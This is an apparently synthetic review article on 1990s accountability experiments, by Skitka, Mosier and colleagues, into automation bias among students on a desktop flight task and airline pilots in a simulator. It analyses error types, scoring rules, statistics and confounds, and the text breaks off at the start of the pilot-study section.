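# Accountability experiments on automation bias in students and pilots, 1994–2000

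## Automation bias, accountability and the research programme

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue, such as a computer's warning or recommendation, instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The term also covers the resulting errors. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, with Mark Burdick, Susan Heers and other colleagues, tested whether people make fewer of these errors when they expect to have to justify their performance to someone. University students did a simplified flight task on a desktop computer, and airline pilots flew in a part-task simulator, which reproduces some of a cockpit's displays and tasks. Students who were told they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors. Similar instructions had no significant effect on the pilots, although pilots who said they had felt accountable checked the automation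 more and made fewer errors.

The question arose in aviation. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on part of the work, Skitka describes how the industry and the safety agencies automated the cockpit because human error was behind many accidents. Flight management computers came to fly the aircraft, navigate, calculate fuel-efficient paths and detect faults. Nuclear power plants and medical diagnosis were also becoming more automated. Skitka accepts that such aids are generally accurate and that aeroplanes fly safely with them, but she is concerned about the occasions when the operator has to notice that the computer has missed something or got it wrong. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) describe it as a paradox that an aid employers introduce to reduce human error may simply change the types of error people make.

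### Omission and commission errors

In *Automation Bias*, their account of the pilot experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues say the bias is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is roughly that nothing is wrong if no alert appears, and that any alert that does appear is correct. Each half of the rule leads to a different kind of mistake.

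An omission error is a failure to respond to an event because the automated aid did not signal it. Suppose a crew enters a newly assigned altitude, the autopilot fails to level off there, and no alert sounds. The altimeter shows the aircraft climbing past the assigned altitude, but the pilots do not check it because they are relying on the system to warn them of a deviation.

A commission error is following an automated directive that contradicts other available and more reliable information. Skitka gives a cockpit example, modelled on an incident that Mosier, Palmer and Degani used in a full-flight simulation in 1992. The crew must decide which of two engines to shut down. The automated monitoring system indicates severe damage to one engine, while the traditional gauges point to the other. A crew that follows the automated system and disregards the gauges may shut down its only good engine.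 People can make this error because they never look at the gauges, or because they look but give the readings too little weight, which psychologists call discounting. A count of commission errors does not distinguish between these two causes.

Pilots also miss events when they have no automated aid, because they are tired or busy with something else. To attribute a missed event to automation bias, an experimenter has to show that the same person would probably have caught it without the aid. Skitka's group compared 40 undergraduates who had an automated monitoring aid with 40 who did not. The aid announced events on screen and told the students what to do, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events, so neither group received a prompt for those six. On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six and the unaided students missed 0.18.

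That is a large gap on identical events, and general inattention doesn't easily explain it. The unaided group's near-perfect score needs qualifying, because Skitka counted any button press, right or wrong, as a sign that the student had noticed the event. On the 88 events that involved no failure of the aid, only correct responses counted, and the unaided students scored 71.85. They were better at noticing events than at responding correctly. The lenient rule applied to both groups on the six critical events, so the difference between them still stands.

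Automation bias also differs from justified reliance on a good aid. The aid in this experiment missed six events and gave a wrong directive on six more, so it was right on 88 of 100. A student who did exactly what it recommended and nothing else would have scored 88. Aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses and unaided students 83.68, so relying on the aid helped overall. Some of that reliance was still an error because the same screen showed more accurate information. The experimenters had told the students that the gauges and the map were always accurate and that the aid was not, and the students remembered at least that the first two were always accurate. When no better source is available, a person who follows a usually reliable aid and makes a mistake has been unlucky, and the mistake is not evidence of bias.

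The error counts measure departures from instruments that were known to be accurate, not how much checking would have been worth the effort. They therefore do not rule out that a busy operator is right to check only some of the time, since each check takes attention from something else.

### Accountability and its neighbours

In social psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments or actions to someone else. It is a state of mind at the time of acting, and it can affect behaviour even if nobody ever asks for the justification. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a thesis that reviews this literature, notes that writers on public administration usually use the word for a power relation, in which an agent owes duties to those who control his or her tenure in office.

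Responsibility is closely related to accountability, but Wilkins, following the ethicist Thomas Bivins, distinguishes the two. A responsibility is an explicit obligation laid down in advance, whereas accountability is a readiness to explain what one did or failed to do. A pilot is responsible for holding the assigned altitude whether or not anyone will later ask about it. One of the experiments in Skitka's final report gives some reason to think that the difference matters in practice. The experimenters told one group of students that they *could* check the aid's directives and another that they *must*. The students who were told they must check averaged 3.31 commission errors out of six, not significantly fewer than the other group's 3.84. A third group, whom the experimenters also taught about the two types of error and how to prevent them, did better, at 2.59. Telling people that checking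 is their duty evidently does little on its own. The experiment did not test whether it does more when people expect to answer for the result.

Reward is easier to separate from accountability, although business writers often discuss accountability together with rewards and punishments. A cash bonus for each correct response gives participants a reason to try harder without requiring them to explain their answers to anyone. Participants can also expect a probing interview when no money or grade depends on it.

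Being watched is harder to separate from accountability, because the audience to whom people must justify themselves may be in the room. The presence of others can change performance by itself. In 1920 Floyd Allport found that 93 per cent of his participants produced more word associations with others present than alone. Later findings were more mixed, and in 1965 Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of others strengthens whatever response is already dominant, good or bad. People may also make less effort when they share a task, an effect called social loafing. In 1989 Harkins and Szymanski found that three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when detecting brief flashes on a screen, a task close to that of an operator of automated equipment.

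To test the effect of company directly, Skitka had 48 students fly the simulated task alone and another 96 fly it in pairs, with one as pilot and the other as co-pilot. She told both members of each pair to monitor the displays. The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. The co-pilots were also working through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, so they can hardly have been attentive observers, and neither student had to explain anything to the other. The experiment therefore didn't test accountability, but it makes it less plausible that having a second person in the cockpit is enough to reduce these errors.

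### When accountability improves judgment

The case for accountability as a remedy rested on experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in the 1980s. In a 1983 experiment, people read the evidence in a murder trial with either the incriminating or the exonerating facts first. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave more weight to whatever they had read first, which is called the primacy effect. The effect faded among those who learned before reading that they would have to defend their view. In 1985 Tetlock reported a similar result for the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's conduct by their character while neglecting their circumstances. In 1987 he and Jae Il Kim found that accountable people processed information more vigilantly, thoroughly and self-critically.

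Timing mattered in all three experiments. People who learned only after seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves showed about the same biases as people who never expected to. By then they had formed an impression, and expecting an interview could not change how they had taken in the evidence.

The effect of accountability also depended on whether people knew their audience's views. In another 1983 experiment, Tetlock asked people for their thoughts on controversial political questions. Those who knew the views of the person they would have to face tended to shift their own position towards that person's, while those who did not know thought in a more complex way, apparently because they had to anticipate objections from several directions. In 1989 Tetlock, Skitka and Richard Boettger added a condition in which some participants committed themselves to a position before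 writing down their thoughts. Accountability then made them more rigid, and they spent their effort defending what they had already said. Skitka came to automation from this research, in which accountability could produce conformity or self-justification as readily as careful thought.

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the field in 1999. According to Wilkins's summary, they concluded that accountability helped most when people learned of it before deciding and faced an unknown audience. Wilkins objects that real audiences are seldom unknown, since employees know their managers. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the effect in Tetlock's experiments depended on people not knowing the audience's *views*. A pilot may know the chief pilot well and still be unable to guess their view of a particular decision.

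Conformity is also much less of a danger on a monitoring task, because whether a gauge has entered its red zone is not a matter of opinion. A participant who wants to please the experimenter, and assumes the experimenter wants correct responses, has good reason to check the gauge.

### From judgment to monitoring

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) explained the reasoning behind the new experiments in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. Accountability had already reduced a broad array of biases that come from shortcuts, so it might also reduce errors with automated aids if people make those errors by using a shortcut in place of vigilant information seeking. They added that nobody had yet established how far the effect extended to "performance situations", where people must carry out a task over time as well as reach a judgment.

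The doubt was serious, partly because "vigilance" had two meanings. For Tetlock's participants, it meant carefully weighing evidence that was all in front of them, with time to think before giving an opinion. For someone monitoring a cockpit display, it means sustained attention to instruments for rare or unannounced events. Skitka's students had to keep this up for more than an hour while steering a symbol with a joystick. Thinking more carefully about the information they had would not tell them what was on a gauge they had not looked at. To reduce omission errors, accountability would have to change where people looked and how often, and none of the earlier experiments had measured anything like that.

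Accountability had a better chance of reducing commission errors, because a directive from the aid gives the operator a definite moment to stop and compare it with the gauges. This is closer to the situation of a juror who must decide how far to trust a piece of evidence.

Social pressure could also backfire. According to Zajonc's theory, an audience strengthens a person's dominant response. When Skitka planned the experiment with pairs, she assumed that the dominant response was to attend to the system and respond correctly. But if people have come to follow the aid out of habit, the theory predicts that social pressure will strengthen that habit.

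Some support for the hopeful view came from a questionnaire given to the aided students after the 80-person experiment. Those who agreed that the aid had allowed them to off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. Among 39 students, the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. If people err because they have handed the job to the computer, then expecting to answer for the job might lead them to take it back. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the students answered after the task, and someone who has followed the aid throughout may say it carried the responsibility because that is what happened. The students' estimates of the aid's reliability are also hard to reconcile with blind faith. They relied on it heavily even though they thought, on average, that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it in fact announced 94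 per cent.

### The reports and the experiments behind them

Skitka led a research group at the University of Illinois at Chicago. Mosier was at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, through the San Jose State University Foundation, and later moved to San Francisco State University. Burdick published on the subject from Illinois in 1996 and was at Ames by 2000. The collaborators studied accountability in students and professional pilots at the same time.

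The earliest report is *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task*, by Heers, Marchioro, Mosier and Skitka (1994). "Low fidelity" means that the task resembles flying only in outline. The report takes up one page in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting that October, which is too short to include the methods and statistics a reader would need to weigh it as a separate experiment. Its value is mainly historical, since it shows that the group was studying accountability and automation together by 1994, four years before the pilot article.

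Several conference papers followed in 1996. In August, Burdick and colleagues presented results from "two sample populations" at a symposium on human interaction with complex systems in Dayton, Ohio. The NASA abstract by Mosier and colleagues from the same year identifies the populations as students and commercial pilots. Both papers compare participants by whether they *perceived* themselves as accountable. They therefore examine felt accountability, which participants report themselves, rather than imposed accountability, which the experimenter assigns by telling some participants that they will have to justify their performance. This limits what the results can prove, because people who report feeling accountable may differ from the rest in other ways.

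The pilot experiment appeared as a full article in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* in 1998 and was later reissued as a book chapter with the same title, authors and abstract. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a full article on the student accountability experiment in 2000. These articles very likely describe the data announced in the 1996 conference papers, since they have nearly the same authors, the same two kinds of participant, and the same finding about pilots who felt accountable. This is an inference, because the 1996 abstracts do not link their participants to those in any later article. Still, treating the conference papers as independent confirmation would risk counting the same people twice, so it is prudent to count only one accountability experiment with students and one with pilots.

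Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid to students who did it without one. This is almost certainly the 80-student experiment from Skitka's final report. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the 1999 article, gives the same number of volunteers and the same division into halves, and the design also matches.

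The abstract of the 1999 article reports that the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones, while the final report puts the aided group ahead by five correct responses in a hundred. These statements can both be true of the same data, because the unaided students did better on the events that the aid failed to announce, while the aided students did better over the whole session because the aid was usually right. Aviation Today concluded that the disparity should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. An experiment with undergraduates at a desktop computer is weak support for that conclusion, and the overall scores weaken it further.

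The 80 students in this experiment received no instructions about accountability. Their results are a baseline, showing that an aid of this kind leads to errors that people do not make without it. The other studies in the final report serve the same purpose. They include the experiment with pairs and three sets of written scenarios, in which 70, 69 and 61 students chose between a computer's advice and gauge readings. Across these studies, Skitka varied training, risk, the stated reliability of each source, and whether students worked alone or with someone else, but she did not vary whether they expected to justify what they did.

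## The students' flight task and how errors were counted

The students used W/PANES (Workload/PerformANcE Simulation), a program that NASA's Ames Research Center produced in 1989 to imitate the monitoring and tracking involved in flying a commercial aircraft. Skitka ran it on a desktop computer with a 14-inch colour monitor. Three quadrants of the screen showed the student's tasks, and the fourth showed messages from the automated monitoring aid (AMA).

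### The display and the session

A target circle moved continuously in the top right quadrant, and the student used a joystick to keep a symbol for their own aircraft lined up with it. Horizontal corrections represented heading and vertical ones represented altitude. The program generated the target's path by adding sine waves, which made its movement smooth but hard to predict. Tracking went on throughout every trial and took more steady attention than anything else on the screen.

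The lower right quadrant showed a map, on which a pink square representing the aircraft moved from left to right past red and blue triangles called waypoints. When the bottom right corner of the square touched the top of a triangle, the student had to press a button, Alpha for red or Beta for blue, as if radioing the aircraft's position to a communications tower. Coloured dots on the buttons showed which colour each button was for.

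The lower left quadrant contained a set of gauges, each with a red zone at the top and the bottom. The pointers moved constantly but mostly stayed in the normal range. When one entered a red zone, the student had to press that gauge's button. When three did so at once, the student had to press a single "gauge reset" button instead. If the student pressed nothing, the program returned the gauge to a safe value after ten seconds. A student therefore had to look at the gauges at least once every ten seconds while steering to be certain of catching every gauge event without help.

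The AMA's messages appeared in the top left quadrant, so a student could attend to the joystick until one appeared and then press the button it named.

Each student worked alone in a cubicle. The experimenter explained every type of event, answered questions and went to a separate station. The student then did two five-minute practice trials, with feedback after each, followed by eight trials of 8 minutes and 20 seconds with a break halfway. The eight trials contained 100 events, about one every 40 seconds. Of these, 56 involved a single gauge, 22 involved three gauges and 22 occurred at waypoints. The experimenters used twelve trial orders so that the sequence of events would not distort the results.

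### What the students knew about the aid

The experimenters told the aided students that the AMA could give faulty information about an event or fail to detect one. According to Aviation Today, they also described the aid as highly reliable. They did not mention an AMA to the students without an aid.

Skitka explains that the usual W/PANES training allowed students to check the aid's directives but did not require them to. When she repeated the task with pairs of students, she also stressed that their job was to perform correctly and accurately.

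Ignorance of the instructions explains little of the students' results. On the questionnaire after the trials, only three of the 40 aided students said that the AMA was 100 per cent reliable. Those three also estimated that it had sometimes missed an event or given a wrong directive, so Skitka kept them in the analysis.

### Scoring the aid's failures

Each student had six opportunities to make an omission error, when the AMA did not announce an event, and six to make a commission error, when it gave a wrong directive. Skitka spread each kind of AMA failure evenly over single-gauge events, three-gauge events and waypoints.

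If three gauges move into their red zones together and the AMA displays nothing, the student has ten seconds to press the reset button. Pressing the button for one gauge instead is wrong, but under Skitka's lenient rule a student makes an omission error only by pressing nothing at all.

If the AMA tells the student to press reset while all the pointers are in the normal range, the student should not press it. A student who does makes a commission error, whether or not he or she looked at the gauges first. Pressing a different button is also a mistake, but it doesn't count as a commission error because the counting rule required the response to match the directive.

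Both rules are narrow, so some poor responses were not counted as errors. For example, a student who accidentally pressed a button during an unannounced event could avoid an omission error without noticing the event. The counts are better read as the number of times students missed an event completely or followed an incorrect direction from the aid than as a total of all their mistakes.

### Results with and without the aid

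In the 80-student experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, the aided and unaided groups faced the same schedule of events. The table shows the average number of events counted as correct, from Skitka's final report. For the six unannounced events, any response counted as correct.

| Events, by what the AMA did for the aided group | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
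| Correct directive | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| No message | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | 6.01 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka gives no separate score for the unaided students on the six wrong-directive events. The 6.01 is their total minus their other two scores. She evidently credited them with all six, since they had received no directive to follow.

With the aid, students gave 11.18 more correct responses when it worked, 2.26 fewer on the unannounced events, and 3.92 fewer where they followed a wrong directive. The net gain is 5.00, which matches the difference between the two totals apart from rounding.

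That gain depends heavily on how often the aid failed. If students had kept responding to each type of event at the same rates, the gain would have disappeared once the aid failed on about 20 events in 100 instead of 12, with the failures still split equally between the two kinds. Students would probably have trusted a worse aid less, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The gap on the unannounced events is also large compared with the differences between individual students, at about one and a half standard deviations. Skitka tested it with an F-test, which compares the difference between group averages with the variation inside the groups, and reported F(1, 62) = 44.32. In a simple comparison of two groups, the 62 would be the number of students minus two, implying that she analysed only 64 of the 80. This is probably a misprint. For two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂,

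F = (difference between averages)² ÷ [variance within groups × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

Her reported variance of 2.28, with 39 aided and 40 unaided students, gives 2.26² ÷ [2.28 × (1/39 + 1/40)], or about 44.2. Two groups of 32 would give only about 35.8. Her tests of the other scores also imply 79 students, so one aided student, rather than sixteen people, seems to be missing from the analysis.

The number of commission errors varied widely between students. Skitka's percentages correspond to 39 students. One never followed a wrong directive, two followed one once, seven twice, six three times, five four times, nine five times, and nine all six times. The average of 3.92 therefore combines a large group who nearly always complied with a smaller group who usually did not.

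### The figures of 41 and 65 per cent

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, and the unaided students missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. In discussing her results, Skitka gives the unaided students 97 per cent accuracy on these events, which agrees with their average. But she gives the aided students 65 per cent, though their average implies 59 per cent.

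The average is more likely to be right. Aviation Today's summary of the published article gives miss rates of 41 per cent with the aid and 3 per cent without it. The totals in Skitka's report also support the average. The aided students' three scores add up to the 88.67 she reports, whereas 65 per cent accuracy on the unannounced events would have raised the total to 89.01.

She may have confused two results, because 3.92 commission errors out of six is also 65 per cent, and Aviation Today gives 65 per cent as the rate at which students followed wrong prompts. Read alone, her discussion implies that aided students missed 35 per cent of the unannounced events, which understates the problem. Either figure is more than ten times the unaided rate, so the main finding holds whichever is correct.

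### What the comparison establishes

Because the experimenters decided who had the aid, the gap on the unannounced events probably means that having the aid caused most of the misses.

The 3 per cent rate is less useful as a measure of how well people monitor gauges in general. Unaided students got about 16 of the 88 other events wrong. If they missed only 3 per cent of those events, then 13 or 14 of the 16 mistakes must have been wrong or badly timed button presses, which seems a lot for a task with labelled buttons. The six unannounced events may have been easier to notice than most. That would not explain the difference between the groups, but it might make the unaided students look more vigilant than they were over the whole session.

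The experiment also doesn't show how the aid caused the misses. Aided students had an extra quadrant to read, which could have drawn their eyes from the gauges even if they didn't trust its messages. They had also learned to expect a prompt. Aviation Today lists several explanations that the researchers favoured, including mental short cuts, working less hard on a shared task, and deferring to the computer as an authority. All of these predict more misses with an aid, so comparing the two groups can't show which are right.

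The joystick task probably contributed to the missed events. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, concludes that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. In W/PANES, steering competed with monitoring continuously. The 41 per cent rate therefore applies to people who were doing both at the same time, and someone who only had to watch the gauges might miss far fewer events.

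There is no equivalent comparison for commission errors, because people without an aid cannot follow its directives. The 65 per cent rate measures how often students complied with wrong advice, not how often they would have pressed the same buttons wrongly with no advice. Skitka could have counted the unaided students' button presses at the corresponding moments, but in her totals she counted them as having made no errors on these events. This assumption is plausible, since they had little reason to press anything, but she did not test it. Aviation Today does not mention this problem when it compares the aided students' performance under wrong prompts with that of volunteers who used only the instruments.

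Other tasks allow a fairer test. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) had participants detect conflicts between aircraft in simulated air traffic control, with or without an aid, so unaided errors were possible too. Participants were more accurate than in the manual condition when the aid was right, and they made more errors when it was wrong. Aviation Today also mentions a separate study in which 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, against 25 per cent of those with paper checklists. It gives too little detail for this to be strong evidence, but the result is in the same direction. Both results make it more likely that wrong directives caused most of the students' commission errors, although neither provides the missing rate for W/PANES.

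The compliance also appeared in another group of students. In the experiment with pairs, Skitka used four trials instead of eight, again with six opportunities for each kind of error. Participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors across all conditions, some of which included extra training. Those given the usual instructions averaged 3.84 commission errors, close to the 3.92 in the first experiment.

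### Whether following the aid was a bias

Skitka herself asked how far the results show that automation bias "is in fact, a bias". Following the AMA was arguably reasonable. Of its 94 directives, 88 were right, so a student who checked every one would have made about 16 checks for each wrong directive caught, and each check took attention from the joystick. The students took part for course credit, and following an occasional wrong directive had no consequences outside the laboratory.

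Checking took little effort, though, because the message indicated where to look and the gauges and map were on the same screen. Once a student had seen that a gauge contradicted the AMA, the AMA's good record was no reason to follow it, because the student knew that the gauges were always right.

If students skipped checks to save attention for something more valuable, they should have benefited elsewhere. Skitka found no significant difference in tracking between the aided and unaided students. Both groups also found the experiment equally difficult and reported the same effort. This is evidence against a sensible trade-off, but it is not decisive. The tracking test could have missed a small difference, and students who had tried only one version of the task could not compare its difficulty with the other's.

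The aided students must have used the gauges and the map some of the time, because they scored about five points lower on the AMA's correct directives and 5.64 points higher on its failures than someone who always followed it would have. Skitka notes that they performed at almost exactly the AMA's level of reliability, but the match between 88.67 and 88 is largely a coincidence and doesn't show that they simply copied it.

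Beating the unaided group is also a low standard for judging how well people used the aid. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) studied people working with an aid that was 93 per cent reliable, almost the same as the AMA, and described how people usually use such aids as suboptimal. If the aided students in W/PANES had compared every directive with the instruments and believed the instruments, they would have avoided all their commission errors. With their other scores unchanged, they would have averaged 92.59.

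"Bias" is therefore a fair description of most of the commission errors, given what the experimenters had told the students. The omission errors are harder to classify. No message prompted the aided students to look, and to catch all six events they had to scan the gauges and the map for over an hour, with an unannounced event about once every 11 minutes. They might reasonably have decided that this was not worth the effort. But they could probably have caught more of the events, at least while they had a reason to keep looking, because the unaided students, who had to scan, noticed nearly all of the same events with no significant loss in tracking.

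## What happened when students expected to justify their performance

In the 80-person experiment, students with an aid that usually told them what to do had little reason to keep scanning the gauges. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment that gave students a reason by making some accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both instructions lowered rates of automation bias. The article's abstract gives the direction of the effect but no error rates, so it does not show whether accountability prevented a few of the errors or most of them.

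According to Wilkins, the researcher in the earlier accountability experiments posed as an authority figure and was present during the session. The students therefore probably expected to answer to the researcher. They had probably also received the group's usual training, in which checking the aid was optional.

### How large the effect could be

In the group's experiments without accountability instructions, the error rates were 41 per cent for omissions and 65 per cent for commissions, so accountability could have lowered both considerably. With six opportunities for each kind of error, one fewer error per student lowers the rate by 17 percentage points.

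Students also differed a great deal from one another. In the experiment with pairs, the standard deviation was 1.88 commission errors, and about 32 crews received each type of training. With groups of that size and spread, two averages have to differ by about 0.9 errors, or 16 percentage points, to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the accountability experiment had similar groups and the same number of opportunities for error, the reductions measured were probably at least that large. The true effect could still be smaller, because an overestimate is more likely to reach significance than an underestimate.

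Wilkins cites the experiment and a later one by Shah and Bliss as evidence that accountability reduces both omission and commission errors. Because Wilkins cites them together, the citation is weak evidence that both kinds of error fell in each of Skitka's accountable groups.

A lower error count would not necessarily mean better monitoring, either. Under Skitka's lenient scoring rule, students who expected to explain their misses could have lowered the count by pressing a button whenever they were in doubt, even if they noticed no more events. A student who grew suspicious of the aid and ignored half its directives would make fewer commission errors but would also miss many of the events it announced correctly. Ruling out both possibilities would require the number of unnecessary button presses and the score on events where the aid was right.

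Tracking matters for the same reason. Students who look at the gauges more often have less attention for the joystick, and a student accountable only for accuracy might accept worse steering in return. A student accountable for overall performance has less reason to, since that includes steering. Steering may not have suffered much, though, since the unaided students in the 80-student experiment tracked about as well as the aided ones.

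### Assigned and felt accountability

The abstract of the 2000 article refers to the experimenters *making* participants accountable. In the 1996 conference abstracts, Burdick and colleagues instead describe participants who perceived themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance, and Mosier and colleagues describe participants who perceived themselves as accountable for their strategies for interacting with the automation.

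Results based on felt accountability are weaker evidence of cause, because the experimenters did not assign it. Burdick and colleagues may simply have been describing the assigned groups loosely, since their phrase "accuracy or performance" closely matches the two effective instructions in the 2000 article. The abstract by Mosier and colleagues is harder to read that way. The 2000 article is therefore the best support for the causal claim about students.

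Asking people how accountable they felt is still useful as a manipulation check, a test of whether an instruction produced the intended state of mind. Mosier and colleagues found that assigned accountability had no significant effect on pilots, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the instruction made them feel any more accountable. Wilkins reports finding no way of measuring accountability in the earlier literature, but Wilkins overlooks these comparisons, which depend on participants' reports of having felt accountable.

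Mosier and colleagues also reported in their 1996 abstract that the students who felt accountable were more likely to verify that the automation was correct. Whether this shows a change in checking as well as in errors depends on how the experimenters measured verification. Students could check the gauges and map without pressing anything, and the measures in Skitka's final report are button responses, tracking and questionnaire answers, none of which records where a student looked.

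### Having to justify oneself, or knowing what matters

A student who hears "you will have to justify the accuracy of your decisions" learns that someone will ask for an explanation, but also that accuracy matters, perhaps more than steering or speed. The emphasis on accuracy could by itself explain the fall in errors. If so, an employer could get the same benefit by telling operators to put accuracy first, with no interview or review.

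In her experiment with pairs, Skitka told everyone to perform correctly and accurately, but nobody expected to justify their performance. Students with the usual training still made commission errors at a very high rate, following 64 per cent of the wrong directives, which was about the baseline rate. Omission errors were somewhat lower, at 31 per cent across all groups compared with 41 per cent in the earlier experiment. That comparison is loose, because the same number of failures occurred in a session half as long, and the students in the earlier experiment may have heard something similar about accuracy.

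More pointed reminders also had little effect. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive from the aid, and they made about as many errors of both kinds as the crews who did not. Telling students that they *must* verify directives made no significant difference either, but with about 32 crews in each group, the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from 0.4 more errors per crew to 1.5 fewer, so they don't rule out a substantial benefit.

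Teaching crews about the two types of error lowered the commission rate to 43 per cent, without any mention of justification. Skitka reports that this was significantly better than both other groups (F(2, 72) = 12.80), but her averages and standard deviations imply an F of only about 3.8 if the groups were equal in size. The printed value may be a slip, because it is close to the variation between the groups before dividing by the variation within them. An F of 3.8 is still significant, and so is the advantage over the usual training, but the advantage over the "must verify" group probably is not.

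This makes the stated-goal explanation more plausible for commission errors than for omission errors. Experimenters' instructions can evidently change how often people follow bad directives, even if nobody will question them afterwards. In the experiment with pairs, no instructions significantly changed omission errors, not even the explanation that people tend to miss unannounced events and should monitor the displays without waiting for a prompt. If accountability did reduce omission errors, as Wilkins says, it did something that instructions had not. The contrast would be stronger if both results came from the same experiment, because a reduction of half an error could easily go undetected with groups of 32.

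The overall-performance condition answers part of the objection. Students in it were not told that accuracy in particular was the priority, and they had to answer for their steering as well. Automation bias fell in that group too, so singling out accuracy cannot be necessary for the effect. But "overall performance" also implies that doing well matters and that someone intends to look at the results. A student could easily take it to mean responding correctly, since most of the task apart from steering was responding to events. The condition therefore counts against the idea that a cue about accuracy explains the whole effect, but students may still have tried harder because they thought the task was important.

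### The missing control group

To settle the matter, an experimenter would have to give every group the same goal and vary only what students expect to happen afterwards. Four groups would be enough for the main comparison.

| Instruction to the group | Accuracy is the priority | Experimenter will examine the student's score | Student must explain it |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Usual training only | No | No | No |
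| Goal | Yes | No | No |
| Goal and evaluation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goal, evaluation and justification | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If telling students the goal reduced errors and the other groups did no better, the clear instruction would explain the improvement without any need for accountability. If errors fell further when students knew the experimenter would examine their scores, that would suggest an effect of evaluation, which can make people work harder even when they never have to give reasons. Only a difference between the evaluated students and those who also had to explain themselves would show that justification adds something.

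Another useful comparison would be with students who had to justify a different part of the task, such as their tracking. They would expect the same interview and feel the same general pressure. If they made as many errors with the aid as unaccountable students, then pressure alone would not be enough to reduce errors, and it would matter what people had to justify. Wilkins says that earlier researchers had not tested whether accountability could direct effort towards a specific goal. The accuracy condition in the 2000 experiment was a partial test, because it directed students towards one aspect of their performance.

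Experiments on other tasks have separated some of these factors. Potter (1998), in *Effects of Process vs. Outcome Accountability, Responsibility, and Identifiability on Solution Quality*, examined accountability, responsibility and identifiability, which is whether others can connect a person with their work. Her participants generated solutions to an ill-defined problem, and the accountable ones justified in writing either their solution or how they had reached it. In the flight task, students accountable for accuracy have to defend a score, whereas students accountable for process would have to explain how they had checked the aid. They could not explain this well if they had got a good score by luck.

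*Check the box!*, an experiment on personnel selection with an AI-based system, tested information about system errors and responsibility for the decision in separate groups. In the first task, the control group averaged 12.5 clicks on the detailed pages at the second level of information, the responsibility group 14.5 and the error-awareness group 22.1. Clicks varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 15 to 19, and being responsible for a decision is not the same as having to defend it. Still, the difference between the groups is a reason not to combine a warning about errors with a demand for accountability in one instruction, since the warning could produce most of the extra checking.

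### The experimenter's presence and the length of the session

Wilkins mainly objects that an authority figure was present in the earlier research. People comply more in that situation, and Wilkins cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants gave what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter prompted them to. Most workers do not have a manager beside them all day, so an effect that depends on one would have limited use.

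If both groups worked under the same conditions, the experimenter's presence can't by itself explain why accountable students did better than the others. It might have strengthened the instruction, since students can more easily believe they will be interviewed when the interviewer is nearby. In the 80-student experiment, the experimenter was at a separate station during the trials, so the students had an authority nearby but weren't closely watched. An experimenter who gives spoken instructions and knows which students are accountable may also unintentionally explain the task to them a little more carefully. Recorded instructions would prevent this.

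Wilkins tried to produce accountability with no authority figure present. Forty people played a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated agent. Half were told that they would be interviewed afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in both players' scores. This is some evidence that accountability doesn't depend on having someone in the room, but the control group also had reason to think that the game didn't matter. The groups therefore differed in how important the game seemed and whether they expected to be evaluated, as well as in whether they expected to justify their play. The student experiment has the same weakness, but to a lesser degree.

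The length of the session also limits the finding. Wilkins points out that most accountability experiments seem to have been short and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Students who have just been told they will have to justify their performance may well remember it through a flight task of about an hour. A pilot or plant operator would have to keep checking through months of shifts, and might stop once a few reviews proved routine.

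Comparing the first and second halves of a session could show whether the effect of accountability faded, but the task is poorly suited to this because its six opportunities for each kind of error leave only about three per half. The aid also failed about once every five and a half minutes, far more often than most equipment in use. A student who checked regularly would soon find a mistake and have a new reason to keep checking. Operators of a more reliable system could check for weeks without finding anything wrong, so the expectation of an interview would have to sustain the habit without that encouragement.

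## What the pilot study found about imposed and felt accountability

Airline pilots work for months with equipment that seldom fails, so they are a harder test of accountability than students in a single session. In the pilot experiment published in 1998, telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. In a post hoc analysis, however, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check it against other cues, and less likely to make errors.

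### The simulated flights

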